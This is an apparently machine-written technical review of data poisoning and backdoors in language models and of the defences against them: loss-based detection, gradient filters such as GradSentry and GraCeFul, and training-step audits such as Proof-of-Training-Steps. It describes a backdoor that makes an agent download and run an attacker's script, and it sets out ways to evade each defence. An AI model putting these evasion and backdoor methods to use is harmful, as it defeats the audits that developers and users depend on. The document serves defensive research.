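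These runs did produce one visible side effect. Immediately after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. The backdoor would therefore be easier to detect in a checkpoint saved soon after the poison than in the final model, although a tester would have to try phrases similar to the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that this gives attackers a reason to place their poison early in training.

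### How far the average loss moves

Souly and colleagues measured the text their models generated, not the training loss. But their token counts are enough to estimate what a loss curve could have shown, given an assumption about how badly the models predicted the poison.

The loss is −ln p, measured in nats, as in SEEP, but here p is the probability of a single token. A trained model's loss on ordinary text is roughly 2 to 3 nats per token. For a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, the lowest possible expected loss is ln 200,000, or about 12.2 nats. Suppose, then, that the loss on every poisoned token is 10 nats higher than on an ordinary one. This is a high estimate, because each poisoned document also contains some normal text.

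The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. For the 13B model, the average loss over the whole run rises by

10 × 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000016 nats.

The same sum works for a single batch. Pythia's batches have 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all.

| Loss averaged over | Tokens | Poisoned tokens | Estimated rise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
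| Whole run, 13B model | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.000016 |
| Whole run, 600M model | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.00035 |
| One batch with one poisoned document | 2.1 million | 1,680 | 0.008 |
| One poisoned document | 1,680 | 1,680 | 10 |

A rise of 0.008 nats in one batch is hard to detect because batch losses also vary by chance. If we assume that the average losses of single sequences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, then the averages of 1,024 sequences have a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,024, or about 0.016 nats, which is twice the rise caused by the poison. The 13B model would train on about 124,000 batches of this size, and nobody could tell from the loss curve which roughly 250 of them contained a poisoned document.

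A direct measurement supports the estimate. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained an open model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, after changing 1.8% of them for ten simultaneous experiments. One experiment used 235 million tokens to plant two backdoors, which successfully made the model repeat its prompt or produce gibberish. The original and altered runs started from the same random weights and took the data in the same order, which makes a difference easiest to spot. Even so, their loss curves nearly coincided. The final loss on held-out text was 2.6100 nats for the altered run and 2.6088 for the original. The gap of 0.0012 nats is about 75 times the estimate for the 13B model, but it reflects all ten experiments together. Most of the changed tokens were ordinary text, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the full 1.8% were poisoned.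 Developers would also normally have no unaltered run to compare with.

Poison can also raise the loss by making the model worse at predicting clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different amounts of random poison and found that the increase in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power of the poisoning rate. To measure this general damage, they needed higher rates than backdoor attacks use. They also prove that in a smooth, idealised training problem the damage scales with the square of the rate, so cutting the rate tenfold cuts the damage a hundredfold. The exponents in their real runs were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so it isn't safe to extrapolate the curve down to 0.00016%. But nothing in the curve suggests that the damage from 250 documents would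 be noticeable.

### Looking at single documents

The last row of the table is far more promising. Poisoning has a very large effect on the loss of a poisoned document, so a developer could look for it by keeping the loss of each document. The effect disappears only when the loss is averaged over 260 billion tokens.

A document's loss during pretraining gives less information than the loss trajectory of an image, because a pretraining run usually uses each document once. A developer who wants a trajectory has to go back and test the document on a series of checkpoints. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this for whole batches of ordinary text. The loss on a batch dropped as soon as the model trained on it, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then drifted back towards the level of a model that had never trained on that batch. Such a trajectory would show little for gibberish, because random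 tokens remain unpredictable however well the model learns the backdoor. Their loss can't fall towards zero as the loss on a patched image does, so the developer can see only that the document has a very high loss.

Many harmless documents do as well, because the web is full of garbled characters, part numbers and broken tables. Souly and colleagues expect defences that look for improbable tokens to produce false positives, since anomalies are so common in real data.

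Suppose the 13B model's 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag 2.6 million of them, which would take a person more than 43,000 hours to read at one minute each. Even if the filter also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 10,400 would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

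A developer who only wants clean data can delete the 2.6 million documents without reading them and lose 1% of the corpus, compared with the 40% of images that BaDLoss discards. As with BaDLoss, though, deleting them would not show whether anyone had attacked the model.

For deletion, recall is the more important figure. A filter that removes 60% of the poison would leave 100 of the 250 documents, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But the attacker could plant 625 documents so that 250 remain. At 90% recall they would need to plant 2,500, and at 99% they would need 25,000. The number needed grows quickly as recall approaches 100%.

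All of this assumes poison that is hard to predict, but an attacker whose goal isn't gibberish can write fluent poison, which may not have an unusual loss. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack through the comment sections of web pages, using short questions and answers that favour one company over another. Standard quality filters, which do not use the training model's loss, treated pages with these comments much like pages with real ones. The researchers also tested having a language model rewrite the web text before training, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the fluent false claims kept their meaning.

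### A backdoor stated in plain prose

Fluent poison can also do more serious damage than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) reported planting a backdoor in models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appears, the model issues a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can change the script at any time.

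Researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They used only clean data for all later training, which consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One kind of poison imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to a trigger with a malicious command. The other kind stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary documents, such as a note on a software change mentioning in passing that a certain file path now calls for the command.

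The declarations worked much better. Their most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table gives the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the malicious command, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After all training |
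|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the jump after fine-tuning to the chat format, which the raw pretrained model has not yet learned. A developer who tested the raw model could therefore badly underestimate the backdoor, even with the right trigger. The second trigger, a rare string of ten Asian full stops, was much weaker, reaching 10.5% in the finished 4B models.

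The loss curve would not help much here either, although the poison is about 600 times as concentrated as in the 13B model above. If the model's loss on the declarations were one nat per token higher than on ordinary text, they would raise the average loss by 0.001 nats. The true difference may be smaller or even negative, because a language model wrote the documents and such text is often easy to predict. Hu and colleagues expect anomaly filters to find little signal in the documents. A search for frequently repeated strings might find the web address that all the documents share, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

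The 250-document result doesn't hold for this attack. In five single runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the finished models never issued the command. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a 4B model. With 50,000, it worked on 20.8% in a 1.7B model but only 0.8% in a 4B model trained on more text. Single runs are noisy, but these don't support the idea that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for this behaviour. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

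The poisoned models almost never produced the malicious command on clean prompts. Hu and colleagues tested them on 300 ordinary requests for shell commands, with 32 attempts at each. No model of any size produced the command after any stage of later training. The only exceptions were raw pretrained checkpoints in three of the configurations poisoned with imitation conversations, where the command appeared in at most 0.02% of attempts, or one or two samples. Models poisoned with declarations, the stronger attack, did not produce it on these requests at any stage. General ability was also similar, with the poisoned 4B models averaging 58.5% on pretraining benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

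After the later training, leaks appeared only on prompts that closely resembled the triggered ones. The researchers took the test prompts for the rare string and either removed the string or replaced it with a harmless identifier. Models poisoned with declarations then issued the command in up to 0.06% of attempts, while clean models never did. At the highest rate, a tester would need about 5,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. One sighting would be strong evidence, because a command that downloads and runs a script from an unknown address is hard to explain innocently. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to come across such similar prompts by luck.

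## Gradients of single examples: GradSentry and its rivals

A poisoned example's gradient may reveal it even when its loss is ordinary. In the toy classifier, the poisoned frog and the real airplane had the same label, but the frog's gradient affected the weight for the red square, while the airplane's affected the weight for wings.

A poisoned example might pull the weights of a real model in an unusual direction for a similar reason. Most clean examples reinforce something the model can already partly do, while a poisoned example trains it to link the trigger to an output, which no clean example supports. All the poisoned examples train the same link, so their gradients should also resemble one another, as *BackdoorBench* found for an attack on image classifiers.

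One gradient of a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion entries, which is impractical to work with in full, so detectors use a small part of it, usually from one layer.

### Directions inside an image classifier

In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradients with respect to activations rather than weights. Activations are the numbers that a layer computes for a given image. Each layer has many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of feature anywhere in the image. For every training image, they calculated how fast the score for the image's label would rise if each channel became slightly more active. They put these slopes into a vector, one per channel, and kept only its direction.

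In the toy classifier, this list would be (w₁, w₂) for every image, because the score is a weighted sum. In a deep network, the effect of one channel depends on the others, so the direction varies between images. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that a backdoored model must map both real airplanes and frogs with a trigger to the same answer from very different starting points, and that the directions should reflect this.

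The defender trains a model on the suspect data and needs a few trusted images of each class (ten in the main tests). Within each class, the defender measures the angle between every image's direction and that of a trusted image. The angles fall in a narrow range in a clean class but spread much more widely in the class the attacker targets, where the poisoned images form a separate group. The defender looks for a class whose spread is far outside the normal range, removes the images in it that lie farthest from the trusted image, and repeats the removal several times.

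This method found an average of 96.7% of the poisoned images across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The attacks poisoned 10% of the data, or 5% if they left the labels correct. Its lowest recall was 88%, against an attack that generates a different trigger for every image. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on the loss, found an average of 43% in the same comparison.

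This method first checks whether any class looks attacked, whereas BaDLoss discards 40% of any dataset. The check depends on most classes being clean. If an attacker targets every class, none may stand out, so Yuan and colleagues fall back on a fixed limit for the spread.

They also tested an attacker who knows the method and blends a faint trigger into images that already belong to the target class. With the trigger at 20% strength, the backdoor worked 51% of the time and the standard detector missed every poisoned image. A version that measures angles from 200 outlying images instead of one found 99.5% of them, but its false positive rate rose to 11%. At 10% strength, even this version found no poisoned images, though the backdoor worked only 12% of the time.

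### GraCeFul: sorting gradients into two groups

A language model that writes free text has no classes to compare. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) instead use an algorithm to group the examples. Their method, GraCeFul, uses each example's gradient for the output layer, the model's last weight matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In Meta's open model Llama-2-7B, this matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so each gradient has 131 million entries.

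GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of slowly and rapidly varying patterns. It keeps the slowest-varying 1/64 of these patterns and then reduces each example to a vector of 32 numbers. A clustering algorithm divides the examples into two groups by the directions of these vectors. The defender discards the smaller group, assuming that an attacker poisons only a minority of the data.

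Wu and colleagues chose the transform because earlier work had found that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks in the low frequencies. But the order of the rows and columns in an output layer is largely arbitrary, so it is unclear what a low-frequency pattern means there. They varied the layer and the clustering algorithm in their experiments but did not remove the transform, so it may help only by making the data smaller.

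In GraCeFul, the defender computes all the gradients on the base model, before fine-tuning. The method therefore uses only the first change that each example would make to the model and doesn't follow training over time. This avoids a training run, but the model has not yet learned the backdoor when the defender looks for it.

The researchers tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. It found 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples on three of them and 87% to 89% on WebQA, a set of 3,401 questions from web searches, with almost no false positives on any of the four. About 40 of WebQA's 340 poisoned examples stayed in the data, but the fine-tuned model had an attack success rate of 0%, presumably because 40 were too few to implant the backdoor. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. With gradients from the model's first attention layer,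 the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

### GradSentry: how spread out is one gradient?

GraCeFul compares examples with one another, which works poorly when there are few examples or most of them are poisoned. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example separately. It uses singular value decomposition to split the same output-layer gradient into pieces ranked by strength. The score measures whether one piece dominates or many are about equally strong.

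1. Compute the output-layer gradient for one example on the base model. To save time, keep only the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values of this smaller matrix.
3. Divide each by their sum to get 16 shares, p₁ to p₁₆, which add up to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, and divide it by ln 16, its largest possible value. The result is 0 if one piece has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong.
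5. Draw a smoothed histogram of the scores of the whole dataset. If it has two peaks, put the threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise use 0.7. Discard every example that scores above the threshold.

The calculation is easier to follow with four singular values instead of 16, in which case the entropy is divided by ln 4.

| Singular values | Shares | Entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
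| 10, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.25, 0.17 | 1.36 | 0.98 |

Zhao and colleagues found that clean examples tend to resemble the first row and poisoned examples the second. Their explanation is that a clean example mainly reinforces directions that pretraining has already established, while a poisoned example trains the model on both the normal answer and the response to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

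This is compatible with the toy classifier, in which the poisoned frog changed a single weight, because the entropy measures how widely spread one gradient is, not how similar two gradients are. Poisoned examples could all have widely spread gradients and still pull the model the same way.

### What the tests found

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same four datasets, again poisoning 10% of the data by default. They used four kinds of trigger: rare strings such as "cf" and "mn", a fixed sentence about a film, a pair of words in two different parts of the prompt, and a rewriting of the prompt in the style of the Bible. In all four attacks, the poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link for more information.

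GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate after filtering was always 0%. The number of clean examples it flagged varied by dataset. The researchers report this through the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The table gives the range over the four attacks, and its last column follows from the F1 score.

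| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Recall | F1 | Share of flagged examples that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 94–100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 0.2–0.4% |
| CoQA | 95–99% | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 0.6–0.8% |
| NQ | 96–99% | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | about 5% |
| WebQA | 50–99% | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 42–46% |

For the rare-string attack on WebQA, F1 was 71.5%. With a recall of 1, F1 equals 2P/(P + 1), where P is precision, so P = 0.556. GradSentry therefore flagged about 611 examples, of which 340 were poisoned and about 271 (44%) were clean. Losing these clean examples did little harm, and accuracy on WebQA stayed within two percentage points of the undefended model's in all four attacks.

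The false positives matter more to a defender who wants to know whether anyone attacked the dataset. The 271 examples are about 9% of the clean data. If only 1% of WebQA were poisoned and the false positive rate stayed the same, about nine in ten flagged examples would be clean. On unpoisoned versions of the four datasets, GradSentry still discarded 2.8% of the examples on average and 10.6% of WebQA. GraCeFul, which always forms two groups, discarded 21% on average and 48% of WebQA.

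GradSentry's recall was 100% at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. GraCeFul fails when more than half of the data is poisoned, because the clean examples are then the smaller group. The entropy gap also appeared in six other language models, although the best threshold varied from about 0.70 to 0.80.

The researchers repeated the main tests, fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA, and obtained exactly the same recall and F1 scores, as expected from a filter that runs before fine-tuning starts. This confirms that the filtered data are safe for both kinds of training, but it isn't a second test of the detector.

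### Answer length as a rival explanation

The results on three of the datasets are close to perfect, but the explanation for them is informal. A simpler one follows from a formula that Zhao and colleagues give in their appendix. The output-layer gradient for one example is

Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ) hₜᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens that the model has to predict. For each of these tokens, pₜ is the list of probabilities that the model gave to the whole vocabulary, yₜ is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and hₜ is the model's internal state at that point. Each term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which makes a matrix with only one nonzero singular value. A sum of n such terms has at most n nonzero singular values.

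Developers commonly compute the fine-tuning loss on the answer alone. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether they did. If they did, the gradient can't have more pieces than the answer has tokens, so an answer of n tokens, with n up to 16, can score at most ln n / ln 16.

| Tokens in the answer | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 16 or more | 1.00 |

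According to Wu and colleagues, the clean answers in these datasets average about 5 tokens. The malicious phrase adds roughly a dozen. On FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, the best thresholds for separating clean from poisoned answers were all close to 0.75. An answer of seven tokens or fewer could not have reached them, regardless of its content. GradSentry may therefore mostly measure answer length.

This objection is inferred from the formula and appears in neither the GraCeFul paper nor the GradSentry paper. Neither paper tests clean and poisoned answers of the same length, but the objection can be checked against some of their other results.

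GradSentry had by far the most false positives on WebQA, where it flagged 9% of the clean examples. The training prompt for this dataset asks for a list of all relevant answers, so some clean answers must be longer than a name or a date. The average answer was only 5.2 tokens long, similar to the other datasets, but a minority of long lists would be enough to explain the false positives.

The comparison of layers fits this explanation even better. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the entropy for other weight matrices in Llama-2-7B. In the last of its 32 blocks, five of the seven matrices affect only the prediction at the current position. Like the output layer, they receive a gradient only where the model predicts a token of the answer, so the same ceiling applies. With the automatic threshold, these five matrices and the output layer all gave F1 scores of at least 98.9%.

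The prompt contributes to the gradients of the other two matrices in the last block, which help the model read earlier tokens, and to those of every matrix in the earlier blocks. None of these matrices has the ceiling. One of the two in the last block still reached 92%, but the other and all those tested in the first and middle blocks scored 23% or less. Many scored 18%, the same as a detector that flags the whole dataset. Some signal remained, since three matrices in the middle block would have reached 92% to 95% with a threshold chosen in hindsight. Length could contribute to that signal too, because extra answer tokens add terms to these gradients.

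The test against an adaptive attacker doesn't settle the matter. The attacker added sentences to the prompt and kept only 50% or 70% of the correct answer, followed by the full malicious phrase. GradSentry still found every poisoned example. But with a correct answer of about five tokens, this cut shortens the full response by only two or three tokens, and extra text in the prompt would not change the ceiling. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that the malicious phrase dominates the gradient. They leave open whether an attacker could succeed by optimising the poison for low entropy.

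If length is what matters, the attacker doesn't need to optimise anything to evade GradSentry. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another, such as "yes" with "no" or one company's name with a competitor's, would stay under the ceiling. GradSentry might also work poorly on datasets of long answers, because clean examples would then have enough tokens to fill all 16 pieces.

The 16 tests are also less varied than they seem, because the four attacks use different triggers but the same malicious phrase. GraCeFul's tests used it too. The phrase appears in a tenth of the answers, so a defender could have found it by counting repeated phrases, without calculating gradients. The tests include no comparison with simple baselines like this. Adding a harmless phrase of equal length to some clean answers would show whether GradSentry can distinguish poisoned answers from longer clean ones,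 and testing it on short poisoned answers would show whether it can detect poison without the extra tokens.

### When poisoned and clean examples look alike

Another group of methods has been tested on a harder case, in which the poison changes only a few words of a normal answer. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs and poisoned 5% of them by putting the trigger "TY" at the start of the instruction and inserting "You are stupid!" into the answer. After fine-tuning on these data, three language models insulted the user in more than 99% of tests with the trigger.

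The researchers then took a triggered prompt and the model's insulting reply, and ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to have contributed to that reply. Several of the methods they compared use gradients with respect to the weights. Influence functions estimate how the reply would change if an example were left out of training. TracIn takes the dot product of the example's and the reply's gradients, and LESS compares the directions of compressed gradients. For comparison, they ran the same test on a dataset in which 5% of the examples were openly harmful requests with compliant answers. The table gives the precision among the highest-ranked examples for Llama-2-7B.

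| Method | Harmful examples, top 10 | Backdoor examples, top 10 | Backdoor examples, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Influence functions | 0.1% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| TracIn | 3.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| LESS | 90.4% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 99.6% | 100% | 99.8% |

LESS did well when the bad examples had a different subject from the rest, but it was only slightly better than chance on the backdoor. Li and colleagues think the gradient methods failed because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. An example's gradient averages over all its answer tokens, so a short insult in a long answer has little effect on it, but in the GradSentry tests the malicious phrase made up about two-thirds of a typical poisoned answer. Li and colleagues also found that shorter answers have larger gradients, which skews the results of any method that depends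 on the gradient's size. GradSentry's score doesn't depend on size, and Li and colleagues did not test GradSentry, so their results are only indirect evidence against it.

Their own method, representation gradient tracing, uses the model's internal state instead of its weights. For each example, it records two lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The second is the gradient with respect to the internal state at the first token of the answer, which shows how that state would have to change to make the desired answer more likely. The method joins the two lists and ranks the training examples by how closely their joined lists match that of the bad reply. The trigger probably leaves a recognisable trace in the internal state at the end of the prompt. If so, the method finds the other prompts with "TY" even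 though most of the answer is normal.

The method works only after someone has seen the backdoor in action, because it needs a triggered prompt and a bad reply to match the training examples against. It can find the poisoned examples after an incident, but it can't warn a developer who has seen only normal behaviour.

Training data can also cause unwanted behaviour without any trigger. Fine-tuning on programs with security flaws, for example, can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients connect these programs to the harmful answers. They compared the gradient of each of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with the gradients of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model.

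| Model used to compute the gradients | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 |

The connection was fairly clear in one model and weak in the other, and before fine-tuning it was close to chance in both. This is a bad sign for filters that run on the base model, such as GraCeFul and GradSentry. Reddy and colleagues point out that both look for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response, and insecure code has neither. The choice of harmful answers also mattered. When the fine-tuned Qwen model processed harmful answers written by Mistral, the AUROC fell to 0.247, so the secure programs usually scored higher than the insecure ones.

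Gradients from a base model can still be useful when the defender has many examples of the unwanted behaviour. Reddy and colleagues used about 43,000 unsafe answers as a reference and removed the 20% of a large fine-tuning dataset whose gradients best matched those of the unsafe answers. For a small Qwen model trained on the rest, the success rate of a standard attack on its safety training fell from 47.7% to 37%. In a test with a small Llama model, removing 20% lowered the success rate from 38% to 30%, but removing 40% left it at 39%.

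The method took little compute. Reddy and colleagues used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, calculated gradients for its last four blocks, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They processed all 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. A defender could run this on most fine-tuning datasets, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor has no unsafe answers to use as the reference.

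## Repeating training steps to check a declared recipe: Proof-of-Training-Steps

Filtering poison out of a dataset only helps if the model is trained on that dataset. A company that pays someone else to do the training can't be sure of this. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) give the example of an education start-up that hires a provider to fine-tune a language model on data the start-up has curated. The provider could secretly add examples that plant a backdoor.

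Suppose the trainer declares a recipe, meaning the data in the order used, the model architecture, the settings and the random seeds. An auditor wants to know whether the new checkpoint came from that recipe. The obvious test is to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the checkpoint's.

### From proving effort to proving data

The idea dates from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was meant to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it. It was also meant for developers who spread training over machines they don't trust. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and the batches used between them. A verifier picks some stretches of the log, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint, and checks that the result is close to the later one. The verifier can't require an exact match, because hardware introduces small random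 differences. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training, but later researchers found ways to forge one with less.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) asked how to check which data had produced a model. Repeating whole training runs would settle this, but they point out that a government doing so for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Instead, they repeat only a few stretches of training and check the rest with a test that needs less computing power. For each declared example, they subtract the model's loss on it from the average loss on held-out text. The gap is usually largest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on that example, then fades, much like the temporary drop in loss that Bordt and Pawelczyk measured. Invented checkpoints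 don't show this pattern. Testing 1% of the examples was enough to expose them in a small language model, and the new tests together used about 1.3% as much computing power as the training run.

The loss test works only on examples the auditor knows about, so the auditor has to detect secret additions from the weights. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one of 18 stretches of training, the weights moved noticeably further in that stretch, and repeating that stretch confirmed the mismatch. A backdoor may need far fewer examples, and they say their method can't yet detect one.

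### One step, done twice

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) proposed checking each training step before the next one begins. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), works as follows:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint.
2. The trainer updates all the weights on one batch, then reports the new weights and the recipe, including the batch.
3. The auditor returns to the starting checkpoint, freezes the earlier layers, and repeats the step on the declared batch, updating only the last layers. The cheapest version updates only the output layer.
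4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of the last layers and rejects the step if the distance is too large.

For plain gradient descent, let W be the last layers' weights at the start, η the step size, and ∇L(d) the gradient of the loss on the declared batch d with respect to those weights. The auditor computes

W_auditor = W − η ∇L(d)

and accepts the step if

‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε

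where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences, and ε is the threshold.

The auditor can freeze the earlier layers without changing the update to the last ones, because the gradient depends on the weights before the step, which are the same for both parties. Freezing them saves time because training computes gradients backwards from the output, so the auditor can stop after a few layers. The auditor still has to run the batch forward through the whole model, which takes roughly a third of the work of a training step, so the check can't be much more than three times as fast as training.

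The shortcut is exact for only one step, because after that the trainer's earlier layers have changed but the auditor's have not. When Seddik and colleagues let one of their models train for up to four steps between checks, attacks became harder to detect.

The toy classifier from the beginning can show how an auditor sets ε. Its weights start at (0.5, 0), and the trainer declares a batch of two ordinary airplanes. The auditor repeats the step with a step size of 0.1 and gets (0.6, 0). But the trainer has secretly replaced one airplane with the poisoned frog, so the reported weights are (0.55, 0.1). The distance between the two results is √(0.05² + 0.1²), or about 0.112.

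To judge whether 0.112 is large, the auditor repeats the declared step honestly and measures how much the results vary. Suppose that in 20 repeats the two largest distances are 0.0036 and 0.0041. PoTS uses a quantile of such distances as its threshold. The 95% quantile here is 0.0036, because 19 of the 20 distances are no larger, and the trainer's 0.112 is about 30 times as large as this threshold.

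This threshold would still reject about one honest step in 20, or 50 in a run of 1,000 steps. An auditor who checks many steps needs either a safety margin or a higher quantile, which takes many more honest repeats to estimate. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a similar system for small scientific models, sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own repeats.

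### What the experiments measured

Seddik and colleagues tested PoTS on four chat models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning all the weights. The first of two backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests when the trigger was present, and the second was meant to make it comply with harmful ones. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each batch. The table gives the success rate of the refusal attack.

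| Model | No poison | 10% poisoned | 25% poisoned | 75% poisoned | 75% poisoned, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.2% | 56.4% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Falcon 3, 1B | 2.5% | 42.7% | 69.8% | 75.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1% | 15.7% | 69.3% | 85.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.5% | 24.5% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows that heavy poisoning made three of the models refuse almost everything, which any ordinary test would reveal. The second attack was weaker. At 75% poison, it succeeded 17% to 61% of the time, and in most models it succeeded nearly as often without the trigger. It therefore mainly weakened the models' safety training and barely worked as a backdoor.

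The paper reports a ratio rather than detection rates. The ratio is the distance between a cheating trainer's weights and the auditor's, divided by the distance between an honest trainer's weights and the auditor's. A ratio near 1 means that the auditor can't tell the two trainers apart. When the auditor checked only the output layer, 10% poison clearly raised the ratio in three of the four models. In Llama, the ratio rose only at 50%, even though 10% poison produced the strongest backdoor there. Checking up to five more layers made the attack on Llama visible at lower poison rates. The check took as little as a third of the time of a training step.

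These ratios are encouraging, but they don't show how often a poisoned step would cross a threshold that honest steps almost never cross. They also don't show that the output layer reacts to backdoors in particular, since replacing a tenth of the batch with other clean examples would change the weights too. In another test, the trainer secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps before reporting. The distance grew with the number of steps but hardly depended on how much of the extra data was poisoned, so the auditor was detecting undeclared training whether or not it contained poison.

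A trainer who knows which layers the auditor checks can easily evade the protocol by updating the last layers exactly as declared and putting the backdoor in the earlier ones. The auditor never compares those earlier layers, and the next step starts from the altered weights, so every later check passes too. Seddik and colleagues did not test this attack. An auditor could counter it by occasionally repeating a whole step, which takes as much compute as the original training step.

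### Which steps to repeat

Checking every step of a long run takes too much compute, even at a third of what training used, so an auditor may have to check a sample. If the auditor repeats a random fraction f of the steps, and k steps used undeclared data, the chance of picking at least one of those k steps is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Suppose a trainer secretly scatters 250 poisoned documents over 250 of the 124,000 batches of the 13B model discussed earlier. An auditor who exactly repeats 1% of the batches has a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned batch. But Souly and colleagues also planted a strong backdoor with only four fully poisoned batches, and the chance of including one of those is 4%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that their own system's spot-checks would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching a backdoor planted in a single stretch of training.

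The training log might help the auditor choose which steps to repeat. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) ranked the 200 steps of a fine-tuning run by how unusual their reported loss changes and weight update sizes were. Over three runs, the top 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 in which the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which the trainer had skipped the update. Random picks would have found two or three of each. A few undeclared poisoned documents would probably be as hard to find this way as the skipped updates, since one such document barely changes the loss of a large batch.

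The trainer also writes the log, and can falsify it. Xia and colleagues found that if the trainer smoothed the logged numbers at the tampered steps, choosing steps by the ranking was worse than choosing at random. The auditor needed 92 samples to have a 90% chance of picking a tampered step, compared with 74 for random sampling. Nguyen and colleagues had trainers skip part of the training and fill the gap with slightly altered statistics from genuine steps. No detector that used only the statistics had an AUROC above 0.56 on these runs. Repeating the computation caught them unless the spot-checks missed the skipped part.

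### Honest repeats that don't match

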